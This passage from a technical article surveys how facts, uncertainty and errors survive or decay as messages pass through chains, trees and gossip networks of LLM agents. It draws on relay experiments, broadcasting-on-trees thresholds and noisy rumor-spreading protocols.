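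Most of the loss happened at the first handoff, so the results do not look like steady decay. If each handoff had preserved the same proportion of the advantage over guessing, the two-agent result would imply a score of about 29% for three agents, but they scored 43.5%. Passing probabilities instead of prose also prevented much of the loss. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain that passed along the estimated probabilities of the four options scored 75.2%, while a chain of the same length that passed prose scored 58.1%.

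*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss across 21 open models on mathematics problems. The pipelines had three or four stages, each with its own task, such as listing the given quantities or writing the expression to compute. One version gave each stage after the first only the previous stage's output, while the other also gave it the original problem. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the loss from relying on the messages alone.

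That loss reached 40.5 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which solved 15.0% of the problems from messages alone and 55.5% when it could also see the original. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%, so dividing the work lowered accuracy even when nothing was hidden. The newer Gemma 4 12B lost 37 points in the same pipeline, although it could solve 86.5% of the problems in one call.

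The loss depended heavily on the wording of one stage's instruction. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied what an early stage had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Gemma 3 12B lost in each case.

| What the stage passed on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, the question, and every relationship between the quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |
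| Quantities and the question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A complete and correct list of quantities can still be useless if it omits how they are related. An agent that receives only "40 megawatts, 38 megawatts" can't tell that the second figure has to fit within the first. Such connections are harder to leave out of prose, which may be why prose did better than a list when the instruction did not mention relationships. Asking a list-writing stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss for all nine models tested on this set of problems, and for three of four on another. The effects were smaller for most models than for Gemma 3 12B. Averaged over the nine, leaving out the relationships lowered scores by about 6 points, and writing a list instead of prose lowered them by about 5.

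An evaluation stage can blur the distinctions between cases even when it drops no particular number. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a collector writes a neutral report on a political claim, an evaluator writes a critical assessment of the report, and a decider uses the assessment to rate how true the claim is. Fernandez turned each text into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the average distance between the groups of texts for true, half-true, false and other claims. The collector's report left this distance unchanged, but the evaluator's assessment reduced it by 10.3%. Evaluators in similar pipelines for film reviews and emergency-room triage reduced it by 28.2% and 9.1%, respectively.

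These percentages are uncertain. Most of the experiments used only 50 texts, and an earlier version of the paper put the first figure at 41.7% because the prompts were in Italian and the claims in English. The final ratings are clearer evidence. Of 500 claims spread evenly over five ratings, the pipeline rated 63% half-true and 29% barely true. The collector and the evaluator were both language models rewriting a text, so the loss comes from the evaluator's task rather than from the extra hop.

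Errors can also become harder to recognize as stages transform them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false statements at the first stage of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. Later stages turned a raw figure into part of a calculation, then a sentence in a narrative, and finally a conclusion that an editing agent had approved. GPT-4o recognized 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last.

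Singh and Pawar model this as a Markov process, in which the chance of catching an error depends only on its current form. The probability of an error escaping detection was 24.6% at the first boundary between agents, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. The substation example shows how this could happen. A reader can check a capacity of 400 megawatts against the filing, but once the report says only that power supply places no limit on the project, there is no figure to check. When checks ran at every boundary, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when the same checks ran only at the end of the pipeline.

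In this pipeline a false figure had consequences, because later agents calculated with it, whereas Zeng's relays only copied the false name.

### When later agents remove errors

Later agents sometimes reduce the number of errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. They split each response into claims and scored its unsupported content from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a model's judgment. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

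Two features of the design made repair possible. Each agent saw the original prompt and all the earlier responses, so no fact depended on a single message. The subjects were also well known, so an agent could use what it had learned in training to correct mistakes, which it could not do for a utility's estimate.

Accuracy, meanwhile, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a trade-off between suppressing unsupported claims and preserving facts. Later agents may have lost a few correct statements while deleting or softening doubtful ones. The decline is small, but it means a lower hallucination score does not guarantee higher fidelity.

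*Who Remembers What?* (Acharjee, Aich and colleagues, 2025) compared 700 five-step chains made up of only people, only models, or both. Meaning tended to survive well when a model refined a summary a person had written. The researchers suggest that models can improve on human summaries. However, a model that saw only the summary could not recover what the person had left out.

### Doubt that does not reach the reader

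Most of these experiments score only the claims in a message, not how sure its author was. *Lost in Communication* tests whether an agent's uncertainty reaches the next agent. A subagent answered a question, and an orchestrator, the agent in charge, relayed the reply. The researchers applied four standard methods of estimating a model's uncertainty to both agents, using three open models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

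The subagent's and orchestrator's uncertainties were only weakly correlated, even when the content of the relayed reply was held fixed. The researchers call this vanishing uncertainty. It makes sense because such methods measure a model's confidence in its own output. An orchestrator that reads "40 megawatts" can easily repeat it, so it can be very confident in its message even if the subagent was guessing. Monitoring the last agent's confidence would therefore not reveal the risk that the figure is wrong.

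A designer can ask the first agent to write down its doubt so that later relays can copy it. But Zeng's twelve facts were items such as people, quantities and constraints, and none was a statement of uncertainty. The good results for strong relays therefore do not measure how often a caveat like "pending a study due in March" would survive six hops.

A relay stage can add doubt to a claim or remove it, depending on its prompt. Fernandez's critical evaluator pushed the final ratings away from "true" and toward the middle of the scale. With instructions to look for signs of credibility instead, it moved them toward "true" and "mostly true". A single flip rate for hedges would be wrong in both cases.

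### Which error rates fit the formulas

The decay formula (1 − e)<sup>k</sup> suits relays that only copy, with one adjustment. Zeng's results separate the first hop from the rest, so a better description of survival over k hops is

a(1 − e)<sup>k−1</sup>,

where a is the share of facts that survive the first encoding and e is the loss at each later hop. For the weak relay, precise prose gives a ≈ 0.96 and e ≈ 3.2%, and fixed-key JSON gives a ≈ 0.80 and e ≈ 1.2%. Over 20 hops these rates would leave about 52% of the facts in precise prose and 64% in JSON. Such predictions go far beyond the six hops measured, and they are probably too pessimistic if some facts are more fragile than others.

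The strong relay with the precision instruction lost nothing, so the experiment gives only an upper limit on its loss rate, e. One hundred briefs of twelve facts each, relayed six times, gave it 7,200 chances to lose a fact. If errors were independent, losing none would put e below about 1 in 2,400 with 95% confidence. This is well below 1 in 400, the rate at which a figure has a 95% chance of surviving 20 hops. However, facts in the same brief may be lost together, which would raise the limit. The limit also applies only to short, dense messages and a relay explicitly told to keep everything.

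Pipelines that transform their content need a separate damage rate for each boundary. If boundary i damages a fact with probability e<sub>i</sub>, independently of the others, the fact's probability of survival is the product of the terms 1 − e<sub>i</sub>, so a designer has to measure each e<sub>i</sub>. A rate from one pipeline is a poor guide to another, since a difference of a few words in one instruction moved the loss for Gemma 3 12B from 7.0 to 36.5 points. Most published figures for such pipelines measure something other than e. Ao et al. and Bu et al. measured right answers, which depend on reasoning as well as fidelity, and Singh and Pawar's escape probabilities measure whether a checker notices an error already present.

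For agents that can repair facts, the formula needs both e and r, but Jamshidi and colleagues' average scores give only the net result of damage and repair, which many different pairs of values could produce. The formula for yes-or-no facts also needs the rate at which a relay reverses such a fact, and none of these experiments reports it. Zeng's main score counts a reversed answer and a missing one as the same loss.

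Synthetic briefs made exact scoring possible, but they lack much of what makes real messages hard to relay. Zeng's were in English, came from templates and always held twelve facts. They contained no irrelevant text, and no other fact depended on the one with the planted error. Above all, every relay had to pass on the whole message. An agent that turns a forty-page filing into a paragraph has to leave out nearly everything, and the copying experiments did not test whether it would keep the capacity figure and the pending study.

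## Trees: one source to many readers, many findings to one reader

A chain has one reader at its end, but agent systems usually branch, either outward or inward. In outward branching, a lead agent briefs several relays that each brief several more, which multiplies the copies of a single fact. Comparing those copies can compensate for noise. In inward branching, many agents report to a few, who report to one. Their reports usually contain different facts, so there are no duplicates to compare, and the main concern is how many of the facts reach the top.

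### Broadcasting on a tree

Suppose the source tells b relays whether the utility has finished its study. Each relay rewrites the answer and sends it to b more, for h hops in all. The b<sup>h</sup> agents at the far end are the leaves of the tree. Each rewrite independently reverses the answer with probability δ. Mathematicians call this process broadcasting on a tree, and they ask whether someone who reads all the leaves can still guess the source's answer better than a coin toss, however deep the tree is.

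The leaves together retain information about the source at any depth if

b(1 − 2δ)<sup>2</sup> > 1,

and they lose it if the left side is below 1. This is the Kesten–Stigum threshold, named after two mathematicians who identified it in 1966 while studying branching populations. Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020), in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality*, show that the information also disappears when the two sides are equal, and state the same condition as a limit on the flip rate:

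δ < (1 − 1/√b)/2.

The flip rate must be below about 14.6% for a fan-out of 2, 21.1% for a fan-out of 3, and 34.2% for a fan-out of 10.

If relays reverse the answer 20% of the time (δ = 0.2), (1 − 2δ)<sup>2</sup> is 0.36. With a fan-out of 2, the product of the fan-out and this value is 0.72, which is below 1, so the answer is eventually lost. With a fan-out of 3, the product is 1.08, which is above 1, so some information survives at every depth.

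### Why the threshold involves a square

A short argument that Mossel gives in *Survey* explains the condition. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and add up the leaves. If the source said yes, each hop shrinks a leaf's expected value by the factor 1 − 2δ, just as in a chain. The expected total is therefore b<sup>h</sup>(1 − 2δ)<sup>h</sup>. If the leaves made independent errors, the random scatter in that total would be roughly the square root of the number of leaves, b<sup>h/2</sup>. Dividing the signal by the scatter gives

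(b(1 − 2δ)<sup>2</sup>)<sup>h/2</sup>,

which grows with depth above the threshold and shrinks below it.

But the leaves' errors are not independent. A flip at the first hop gives every leaf below that relay the wrong starting point. Leaves that share a recent ancestor tend to agree, whether they are right or wrong. Above the threshold, this shared error eventually grows as fast as the signal, so the ratio levels off. With a fan-out of 3 and δ = 0.2, the signal settles at about 0.35 standard deviations. Below the threshold, shared error makes the total only somewhat noisier, and the ratio still falls to zero.

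This calculation covers only a reader who adds up the leaves. Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman proved that all the leaves together carry at most the sum of the information each carries alone, and Mossel cites this inequality to rule out cleverer methods. One leaf carries at most (1 − 2δ)<sup>2h</sup> bits about a yes-or-no answer, so b<sup>h</sup> leaves carry at most (b(1 − 2δ)<sup>2</sup>)<sup>h</sup> bits. With a fan-out of 2 and δ = 0.2, that is under 0.04 bits after ten hops and under 0.002 after twenty. A majority vote therefore has the same threshold as the best method, although the best method may guess right more often.

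### One leaf compared with all of them

The threshold does not determine how reliable a particular leaf is, because the path from the source to any one leaf is an ordinary chain, unaffected by the other branches. The table shows how often a single leaf, or a majority of all leaves, gives the right answer when δ = 0.2. The majority figures use a normal approximation for the total.

| Hops | One leaf | Majority, fan-out 2 | Majority, fan-out 3 |
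|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.9% | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 50.3% | 55% | 69% |
| 20 | 50.002% | 51% | 66% |
| Limit | 50% | 50% | 64% |

After ten hops with a fan-out of 3, a reader who could poll all 59,049 leaves would be right about 69% of the time. An agent at a single leaf would be right about 50.3% of the time, no matter how many other agents received the message. Fan-out helps a reader who can poll the leaves, but in most agent systems nobody polls them, because each agent acts on the message it received.

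Even above the threshold, very little information can survive for a reader who polls every leaf. The bounds in Gu and colleagues imply that with a fan-out of 3 and δ = 0.2, only about 0.08 to 0.16 of the original bit survives in the limit. A reader who needs a dependable answer needs a tree well above the threshold. With a fan-out of 10 and the same flip rate, a majority vote would level off at being correct about 97% of the time, but the tree would have ten billion leaves after ten hops.

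How agents collect answers also matters. Suppose they work level by level, with each agent taking the majority of three answers and passing up only the verdict. Mossel reports that this works at great depth only if δ is below 1/6, even if the collecting agents make no errors. At δ = 0.2, the level-by-level vote ends up no better than a coin toss, although one poll of all the leaves would still be informative. Passing up only the verdict discards whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1, which is part of the surviving evidence.

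### How closely agent systems match the tree

The independence assumption fits a lead agent that sends each relay the original filing, so that each relay makes its own mistakes. If the lead agent first summarizes the filing and sends the same summary to every relay, all the branches receive any error in it. With δ = 0.2, that summary would limit the accuracy of every later poll to 80%, however many relays followed.

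Real trees are also irregular. Evans and colleagues' general result replaces b with the branching number, a measure of how fast a tree keeps growing. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018) note in *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* that any tree whose levels do not keep growing exponentially loses the information. Wide fan-out at the start only delays the loss. If a source briefs a thousand relays and each begins a separate chain with δ = 0.2, a majority of the endpoints is right about 58% of the time after ten hops, but barely more than 50% after twenty. Makur and colleagues also show that networks can preserve a bit with far fewer agents if relays combine several incoming messages.

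Relays may also be more likely to change a yes to a no than the reverse, as they probably are with hedges. In that case, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates replaces 1 − 2δ. If relays drop a hedge 38% of the time and add one to an unhedged claim 2% of the time, the result is 0.6, the same as for δ = 0.2, so a fan-out of 3 is still enough. *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) proves that the threshold stays exact when the two error rates are close enough. When they are far apart, some information can survive below the threshold.

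Strong relays that only copy can probably meet the condition easily. At δ = 0.05, a fan-out of 2 already gives 1.62. But nobody can say where a particular model stands relative to the threshold until someone measures its flip rate.

### Facts with many possible values

Suppose a relay copies the substation's capacity with probability c and otherwise picks one of q possible values at random. For a yes-or-no fact, this is the coin-toss version of the chain with c = 1 − 2δ, so the Kesten–Stigum condition becomes bc<sup>2</sup> > 1. Information always survives when this condition holds and is always lost when bc ≤ 1. Between these limits, the outcome depends on q.

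With three or four values, bc<sup>2</sup> = 1 is still the exact threshold if the fan-out is large enough, according to Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022) in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*. With five or more values, some information can survive even when bc<sup>2</sup> is below 1. Lee (2026) finds in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* that the threshold moves to bc = 1 as the number of values grows without limit.

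The easier condition arises because independent mistakes rarely produce the same unusual figure. If two leaves from different branches both report 40 megawatts, the relay where their paths separated almost certainly wrote 40 megawatts too. Lee calls such leaves witnesses. Witnesses exist only if unbroken chains of correct copies reach the leaves. On average, bc recipients copy each relay correctly, so these chains can continue indefinitely only if bc is above 1.

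With a fan-out of 2 and c = 0.6, bc<sup>2</sup> is 0.72, which is below 1, so a yes-or-no answer is lost in this tree. But bc is 1.2, which is above 1, so there is a 5/9 chance that correct copies of the capacity figure persist at every depth. Having many possible values helps in a tree, though it didn't in a chain, because a reader of a tree can recognize matching copies.

That reader needs to know who received which message from whom. Mossel and Peres (2018), in *Information flow on trees*, proved that merely counting how many leaves report each value fails when bc<sup>2</sup> is below 1, however many possible values there are. Relays copy wrong figures as faithfully as right ones, so a false capacity that entered at the first or second hop may have as many copies among the leaves as the true one, and the count does not show which figure is older. A log of senders and recipients can show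 this even when the unlabeled reports do not.

Lee's result also requires errors to be spread thinly over the wrong values. Language models might violate this condition by replacing an unusual capacity with the same typical one. Two matching leaves would then be much weaker evidence, because the relays could have made the same mistake independently.

### Many findings on the way to one answer

When agents report different findings to one reader, a vote cannot restore a finding that a summarizer leaves out. If one agent looks up the substation's capacity and another looks up the land price, neither report contains the other's finding.

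By the data processing inequality, an ideal top agent would do at least as well reading every report as reading summaries. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) therefore treat intermediate tiers as necessary only when the reports no longer fit in the context window, the most text a model can read at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each. With a second tier of 200 summarizers, each condensing 200 reports into 1,000 tokens, the system could cover 40,000 reports.

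*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) argues that dividing the work does not help more of the findings survive. Developers often divide it well before the context window is full, expecting this benefit because real models do worse on long contexts.

He defines yield as the expected number of findings that reach the final answer. Suppose a task needs N findings, and an agent that receives b items includes any one of them in its summary with probability

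r(b) = Cb<sup>−γ</sup>.

C is the probability that an item survives when it is the only one, so it cannot exceed 1. The crowding exponent γ measures how quickly retention falls as the number of items grows. If γ is zero, crowding has no effect.

A flat system has one agent that reads all N findings. Its yield is N × r(N), or

CN<sup>1−γ</sup>.

Now arrange the agents in k tiers of summarizers, each agent reading b = N<sup>1/k</sup> items. A finding has to survive k summaries, which has probability (Cb<sup>−γ</sup>)<sup>k</sup>. Since b<sup>k</sup> = N, the crowding terms multiply back to N<sup>−γ</sup>, exactly the penalty in the flat system. The yield is

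C<sup>k</sup>N<sup>1−γ</sup>.

Each extra tier therefore multiplies the yield by C, with no offsetting benefit. Smaller contexts reduce crowding at each step, but the finding has to get through more steps, and the two effects cancel.

Delegation has another cost, because an agent has to understand the brief that its parent wrote. If this happens with probability μ, a system with k tiers has k − 1 levels of briefs, and

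yield = C<sup>k</sup>μ<sup>k−1</sup>N<sup>1−γ</sup>.

He estimates γ at 0.34, C at 0.571 and μ at 0.939. For N = 100, a flat agent keeps each finding with probability 0.571 × 100<sup>−0.34</sup>, or about 12%, so about 12 findings reach the answer. In a two-tier system, ten agents each summarize ten findings for the top agent, which then summarizes their reports. Each summary keeps about 26% of what it receives, so the two stages together keep about 7%. Misunderstood briefs reduce this to about 6%, so about 6 findings reach the answer. A third tier would leave between 3 and 4 findings.

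The cancellation depends on the power law. If agents instead keep 98% of the findings when they receive up to ten, and do much worse beyond that, two tiers of ten would deliver 96 of the 100 findings, probably far more than a single agent reading all 100. He therefore recommends the widest fan-in at which summaries stay nearly lossless. Zeng's strong relays kept almost all of twelve facts when told to restate everything, so a nearly lossless range can exist for short, dense messages, though a summarizer that has to choose what matters may not have one.

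### Whether an unused link is a lost finding

He's constants come from records of agents at work, not from summaries passing up a hierarchy. He estimated the crowding exponent from 600 traces of research agents that search the web and then decide which links to open. The analysis covered 98,768 links. When a link arrived with 6 to 12 chances left to open something, the agent eventually used it 11.5% of the time if it had already seen 5 to 15 links, and 3.0% of the time if it had seen more than 250. Comparing links with similar numbers of remaining chances gave γ = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.38). Counting which links appeared in the final answer gave a similar value, 0.40.

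The retention constant comes from the same agents. In the 550 cases where a search returned exactly one result, the agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57.1% of the time.

An agent that ignores a link has not necessarily lost any information. The page may be irrelevant, or it may repeat a capacity figure that the agent has already confirmed. He acknowledges that such pages still count as lost, which makes C too low by an unknown amount. If half of the ignored single results were useless, C would be about 0.73, and a second tier would keep 68% of the flat system's yield rather than 54%.

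Part of the crowding effect could also arise because agents have less need for new links. Late in a search, when many links have already arrived, an agent has often found what it was looking for, so new links are worth less to it. Grouping by remaining chances accounts for agents that are about to stop, but not for this decline in value. A falling rate of use could therefore reflect sensible selection as well as crowding.

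Together, the two constants also predict retention poorly. They imply that an agent will mention 26% of the results when a search returns ten and 16% when it returns about 41, but the measured rates in the next turn were 35% and 33%. Between five and 41 results, retention barely fell, with an exponent of 0.13 rather than 0.34. He concludes that items are lost later, as the context fills up, rather than when they arrive, and concedes that one power law does not describe the whole curve.

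The value of μ is based on 1,012 annotated logs of multi-agent systems, in which about one brief in sixteen went off target. Nearly all the evidence that failures increase with the number of briefs comes from one software framework. The analysis also treats a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although the agent may still return something useful.

The algebra shows what follows if summaries obey the power law, but the figures of 12 and 6 are illustrations rather than measurements. A direct test would apply Zeng's method to a tree by planting a fixed list of necessary facts in the source documents and counting how many reach the final answer with one, two and three tiers.

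### What extra tiers buy

He argues that depth protects the top agent from errors. A lower agent's context disappears when it finishes its task, along with any false statement that it didn't report. The top agent's context lasts for the whole task, and removing a bad item from it takes a lot of computation because the model has to reprocess everything that came after. With k tiers, the top agent reads only N<sup>1/k</sup> summaries instead of the N findings that a flat agent would read.

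If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that the top agent reads nothing false is

(1 − ε)<sup>N<sup>1/k</sup></sup>.

With 100 findings and ε = 0.02, the chance is 13% for a flat agent and 82% for a two-tier system. He chooses the depth that maximizes this chance multiplied by the yield, which is two tiers for 100 findings, three for 10,000, and only nine for 10<sup>16</sup>, so even enormous tasks do not need deep hierarchies.

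The 82% figure holds only if a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. That is doubtful, because a summarizer can pass on a false finding as easily as a true one, as Zeng's relays did with the planted name. If summarizers keep 26% of all findings, true or false, the top agent reads about 26 findings, and the chance that all of them are true is 59%. This is much better than 13%, but only because the summarizers discarded three quarters of the true findings. To protect the top agent without this loss, they would have to check what they pass on.

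He's measure also counts a single false item as a complete failure, which He admits is too harsh. For example, a wrong land price may not affect the choice of substation. But a summary can make an error harder to recognize, as Singh and Pawar found in their financial pipeline, so the top agent may read fewer false statements but catch a smaller share of them.

Adding a tier can also reduce cost, because several short contexts can use fewer input tokens than one long one. An agent that keeps everything in one context has to process more text each round. Across 6,567 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, He found that the number of input tokens grew roughly as the 1.39th power of the number of rounds. By He's estimate, two tiers deliver more findings than a flat agent at equal cost once the task exceeds about 403 findings. The median session was far below that point, with 22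 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex.

Only 7.8% of these sessions ever created a subagent, and none had a deeper hierarchy than that. Larger teams sometimes form tiers without being told to. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a test by Anthropic in which a hundred agents had only messaging tools. When they translated mathematics into the proof language Lean, about a dozen became intermediate leaders, but on a knowledge-base task the team stayed flat.

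Comparisons of flat and hierarchical teams have had mixed results. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites one study in which flat teams did better on four tests of commonsense and social reasoning, and another in which a three-layer system did better on reading comprehension and questions that require combining several facts. These tests reward right answers, and a hierarchy can score well by reasoning better or catching mistakes even if fewer findings reach the top. The results therefore do not settle whether He's yield formula is right.

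## Gossip among many noisy agents

In a tree, each relay hears from one parent and has nothing to compare that message with. Agents that keep exchanging messages at random can hear the same fact from several others and revise their answers. Computer scientists call this gossip, and the push protocol is its simplest form. Noise can leave agents with an answer little better than a random guess, although it doesn't slow the protocol down.

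Whether gossip can overcome the noise depends on how agents communicate. If they send messages only when they choose to, a population a thousand times larger needs only about twice as long to learn the source's answer, but if they can only look at what others display, it may need a thousand times as long.

### Sending one noisy bit at a time

In the noisy push model of Feinerman and colleagues, one of n agents, the source, knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the utility has finished its study. The goal is for every agent to end up with the source's answer. In each round, every agent either stays silent or sends one bit to an agent chosen at random. Recipients don't learn who sent a message, and if several agents contact the same one in a round, it receives only one of their messages. Each bit passes through a binary symmetric channel with flip rate δ = 1/2 − ε, so ε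 is 0.3 when δ is 0.2.

An agent could forward its first message at once. The news then spreads fast, but the typical agent's first message has crossed about log n hops, and a message that has crossed c hops is right with probability at most

1/2 + (2ε)<sup>c</sup>.

Because 2ε = 1 − 2δ, this bound decays at the same rate as a single chain, although the exact advantage over a coin toss is half as large as the bound allows. At δ = 0.2, almost none of that advantage remains after ten hops.

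Early errors also affect more agents than late ones. After the source contacts the first agent, the two send equally often, so on average half of the population gets its answer through that agent. At δ = 0.2, there is a 20% chance that this agent received the wrong answer.

Suppose agents instead stay silent until they have heard two messages. At first only the source speaks, so the first agent to hear two messages must get both from the source. By the birthday paradox, this takes on the order of √n rounds, or about 40 for a thousand agents and 1,250 for a million. Even then, only one more agent starts speaking. If all agents rely only on the source, they need on the order of n log n/ε² rounds, because the source can contact only one agent per round.

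### Silence first, then majority votes

Feinerman and colleagues propose a protocol in which agents wait for a fixed time instead of a fixed number of messages. All agents share a clock, which divides the first stage into phases. In the first phase, only the source sends messages, for on the order of log n/ε² rounds. The agents that receive them stay silent until the phase ends. Each then randomly picks one of the messages it received and adopts it as its answer. In the next phase, these agents send their answers in every round, while the agents they reach stay silent until that phase ends. The phases continue this way until every agent has an answer.

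Each middle phase lasts on the order of 1/ε² rounds, long enough for the number of informed agents to grow by a factor of more than 1/ε². Messages therefore spread through a tree with a wide fan-out and few hops. With a million agents and δ = 0.2, a fan-out of 12 reaches everyone in about six hops instead of 20. After six hops, an agent is right about 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.002% after 20.

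The fan-out has to be this large for the right answer to keep a detectable lead. As in a chain, each hop shrinks the lead to 2ε times its previous size. In a group of x agents, chance shifts the fraction that are right by about 1/√x. When each new group is more than 1/ε² times as large as the last, these chance shifts shrink faster than the lead. The Kesten–Stigum condition for trees reflects the same balance, since b(1 − 2δ)² > 1 is equivalent to b > 1/(4ε²).

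When the first stage ends, every agent has an answer, and the right answer leads by a margin on the order of √(log n/n). The second stage amplifies this lead. Each phase lasts on the order of 1/ε² rounds, during which agents send their current answers. Each agent then switches to the majority answer in a random sample of the messages it received.

Suppose that 51% of agents are right, δ is 0.2, and each agent samples 101 messages. Noise reduces the share of right messages to 50.6%, but the majority of 101 such messages is right 54.8% of the time. In a large population, the share of agents that are right therefore rises from 51% to about 55% after one phase, 72% after two, and 99.7% after three. After a fourth phase, practically everyone is right.

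Feinerman and colleagues prove that taking a majority helps even when the lead is tiny by treating each sample as if it formed in two steps. First, every message is a fair coin toss, so the majority is right half the time. Then each wrong message has a small chance of becoming right. The second step can't make a correct majority wrong, but it can correct one that was wrong by a vote or two. Such near-ties are common enough that the lead grows by a factor of at least 1.7 per phase while it is small, so the number of phases is on the order of log n. In a final phase, each agent takes a larger sample, which corrects the remaining errors.

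### As fast as hearing from the source

The protocol takes on the order of log n/ε² rounds. This is within a constant factor of the time it would take if the source sent its message directly to every agent at once.

An agent with a direct but noisy line to the source needs on the order of 1/ε² messages to be right with a fixed high probability. For all n agents to be right, each agent's chance of error must be well below 1/n, which requires about log n times as many messages. At δ = 0.2, for example, 64 direct messages per agent give at least a 99% chance that all of a thousand agents are right, and 103 are enough for a million. Since an agent receives at most one message per round, it needs at least as many rounds as messages.

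The result describes how the running time grows, but the proof does not predict actual running times. At δ = 0.2, the proof requires samples of about 93 million messages because Feinerman and colleagues did not try to keep the constants small. The need for a shared clock is a smaller limitation, since a modified protocol works without one in on the order of log² n extra rounds.

### When agents can only observe each other

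Boczkowski, Feinerman and colleagues (2017), in *Limits for Rumor Spreading in stochastic populations*, reverse the direction of communication. Every agent always displays a message, and in each round it looks at the display of one agent chosen at random. Noise can change what it sees. In this noisy pull model, s of the n agents are sources that know the answer. Any protocol needs at least on the order of

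nδ/(s²(1 − 2δ)²)

rounds before even one other agent is right with probability 2/3.

The reason is that displays reveal very little about the answer. An agent sees a source with probability s/n, and otherwise it sees an agent that has no knowledge of its own. Whether the answer is yes or no therefore changes the probability of seeing a yes by at most s(1 − 2δ)/n. Noise alone produces a yes with probability at least δ, and detecting such a small change against that background takes on the order of

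n²δ/(s²(1 − 2δ)²)

observations. All agents together make n observations per round, so dividing by n gives the minimum number of rounds. The proof lets agents pool their observations instantly, recognize each other without error, and use unlimited memory and computing power. More capable agents could therefore not escape the limit. They don't know in advance which agents are sources, however, and a source can identify itself only through its noisy display.

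If agents can recognize a source without error whenever they see one, a weaker limit applies. Over T rounds, about sT agents see a source. Even if all of them learned the answer perfectly and acted as sources themselves, there would never be more than about sT sources. Replacing s with sT in the first formula gives

T ≥ nδ/(s²T²(1 − 2δ)²),

up to a constant, so T is at least on the order of the cube root of the original limit. This still grows as a power of n. It is also only a minimum, so it does not prove that any protocol is that fast.

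The table shows the three expressions for one source and δ = 0.2, with natural logarithms and all constants left out.

| Agents | Push, log n/ε² | Pull | Pull with a recognizable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77 | 556 | 8 |
| 1 million | 154 | 556,000 | 82 |
| 1 billion | 230 | 556 million | 822 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. Going from a thousand agents to a million doubles the push figure and multiplies the pull figure by a thousand. The 8 in the first row doesn't show that pull with a recognizable source is faster than push, and the 77 and the 556 don't show that push is seven times as fast as pull at a thousand agents. The explicit constant in the proof by Boczkowski and colleagues would reduce the 556 to about 19 rounds, while the constants in the push proof would raise the 77 enormously.

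### Why silence matters

Without noise, both models need on the order of log n rounds to spread a rumor, and researchers had often treated them as nearly interchangeable. With noise they differ, because an agent in the push model can always tell whether a message has arrived. An agent that has heard nothing stays silent, so every message in circulation traces back to the source. In the pull model, an agent without an answer still has to display something, which an observer can mistake for an answer.

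Adding a second bit that means "I am a source" doesn't help much, because noise affects that bit too. Suppose one agent in a thousand is a source and observers misread the extra bit 20% of the time. In a thousand random observations, an agent will on average see a source once, and recognize it with probability 0.8. It will also mistake non-sources for sources about 200 times, so only about one in 250 apparent sources is real.

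Boczkowski and colleagues compared their result with the behavior of desert ants, which return to the nest to recruit help with large food items. They sorted the ants' running speeds into four categories and estimated that an observing ant could mistake each category for each of the other three at least 20% of the time. At 25%, speed would carry no information. Recruitment took longer in larger groups, as the theory suggests, but the groups were too small to test the predicted growth.

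The limit disappears if noise cannot turn every message into every other. In one example, five possible messages lie in a row, and noise can only change a message into its neighbor. The two ends mean no and yes, and agents without an answer display the middle message, which serves as silence. Noise never turns the middle message into either end, so an end message must come from an agent that has the answer. Any agent that sees one adopts and displays that answer, and everyone is right after on the order of log n rounds.

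### Agreement without the source's answer

In the noisy pull model, agents can agree with each other much sooner than they can learn the source's answer. Clementi, Natale and colleagues (2018) compared the two tasks in *Consensus Needs Broadcast in Noiseless Models but can be Exponentially Easier*. Agreement, in which all agents settle on one answer that at least one of them held at the start, takes on the order of log n/ε² rounds. Spreading one source's answer to everyone takes on the order of n log n/ε² rounds, about n times as long.

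The agreement protocol resembles the second stage of the push protocol. Each agent repeatedly collects on the order of 1/ε² observations and adopts the majority answer. If the initial answers are evenly split, chance soon gives one side a lead, and the majority votes amplify it. If one answer starts with a lead on the order of √(n log n) agents, it almost certainly wins. For a thousand agents, that lead is about 83, ignoring constants, so a single source with one vote has almost no influence on the outcome.

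Without noise, agreement is not easier in this way. If all agents start with yes and we switch their starting answers one by one to no, the final outcome must change from yes to no at some point. At least one agent's starting answer must therefore change the probability of a yes outcome by about 1/n or more. When that one answer changes what everyone concludes, information from that agent must have reached everyone. A reliable agreement protocol must therefore be able to spread information from one agent to all, at least occasionally. Clementi and colleagues use this to show that agreement also needs on the order of log n rounds.

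The gap under noise proves the earlier point that agreement is distinct from fidelity. If a planner polls a thousand agents in such a system and all of them say the utility has finished its study, their agreement may show only that they have had time to copy each other.

### Reading more displays at once

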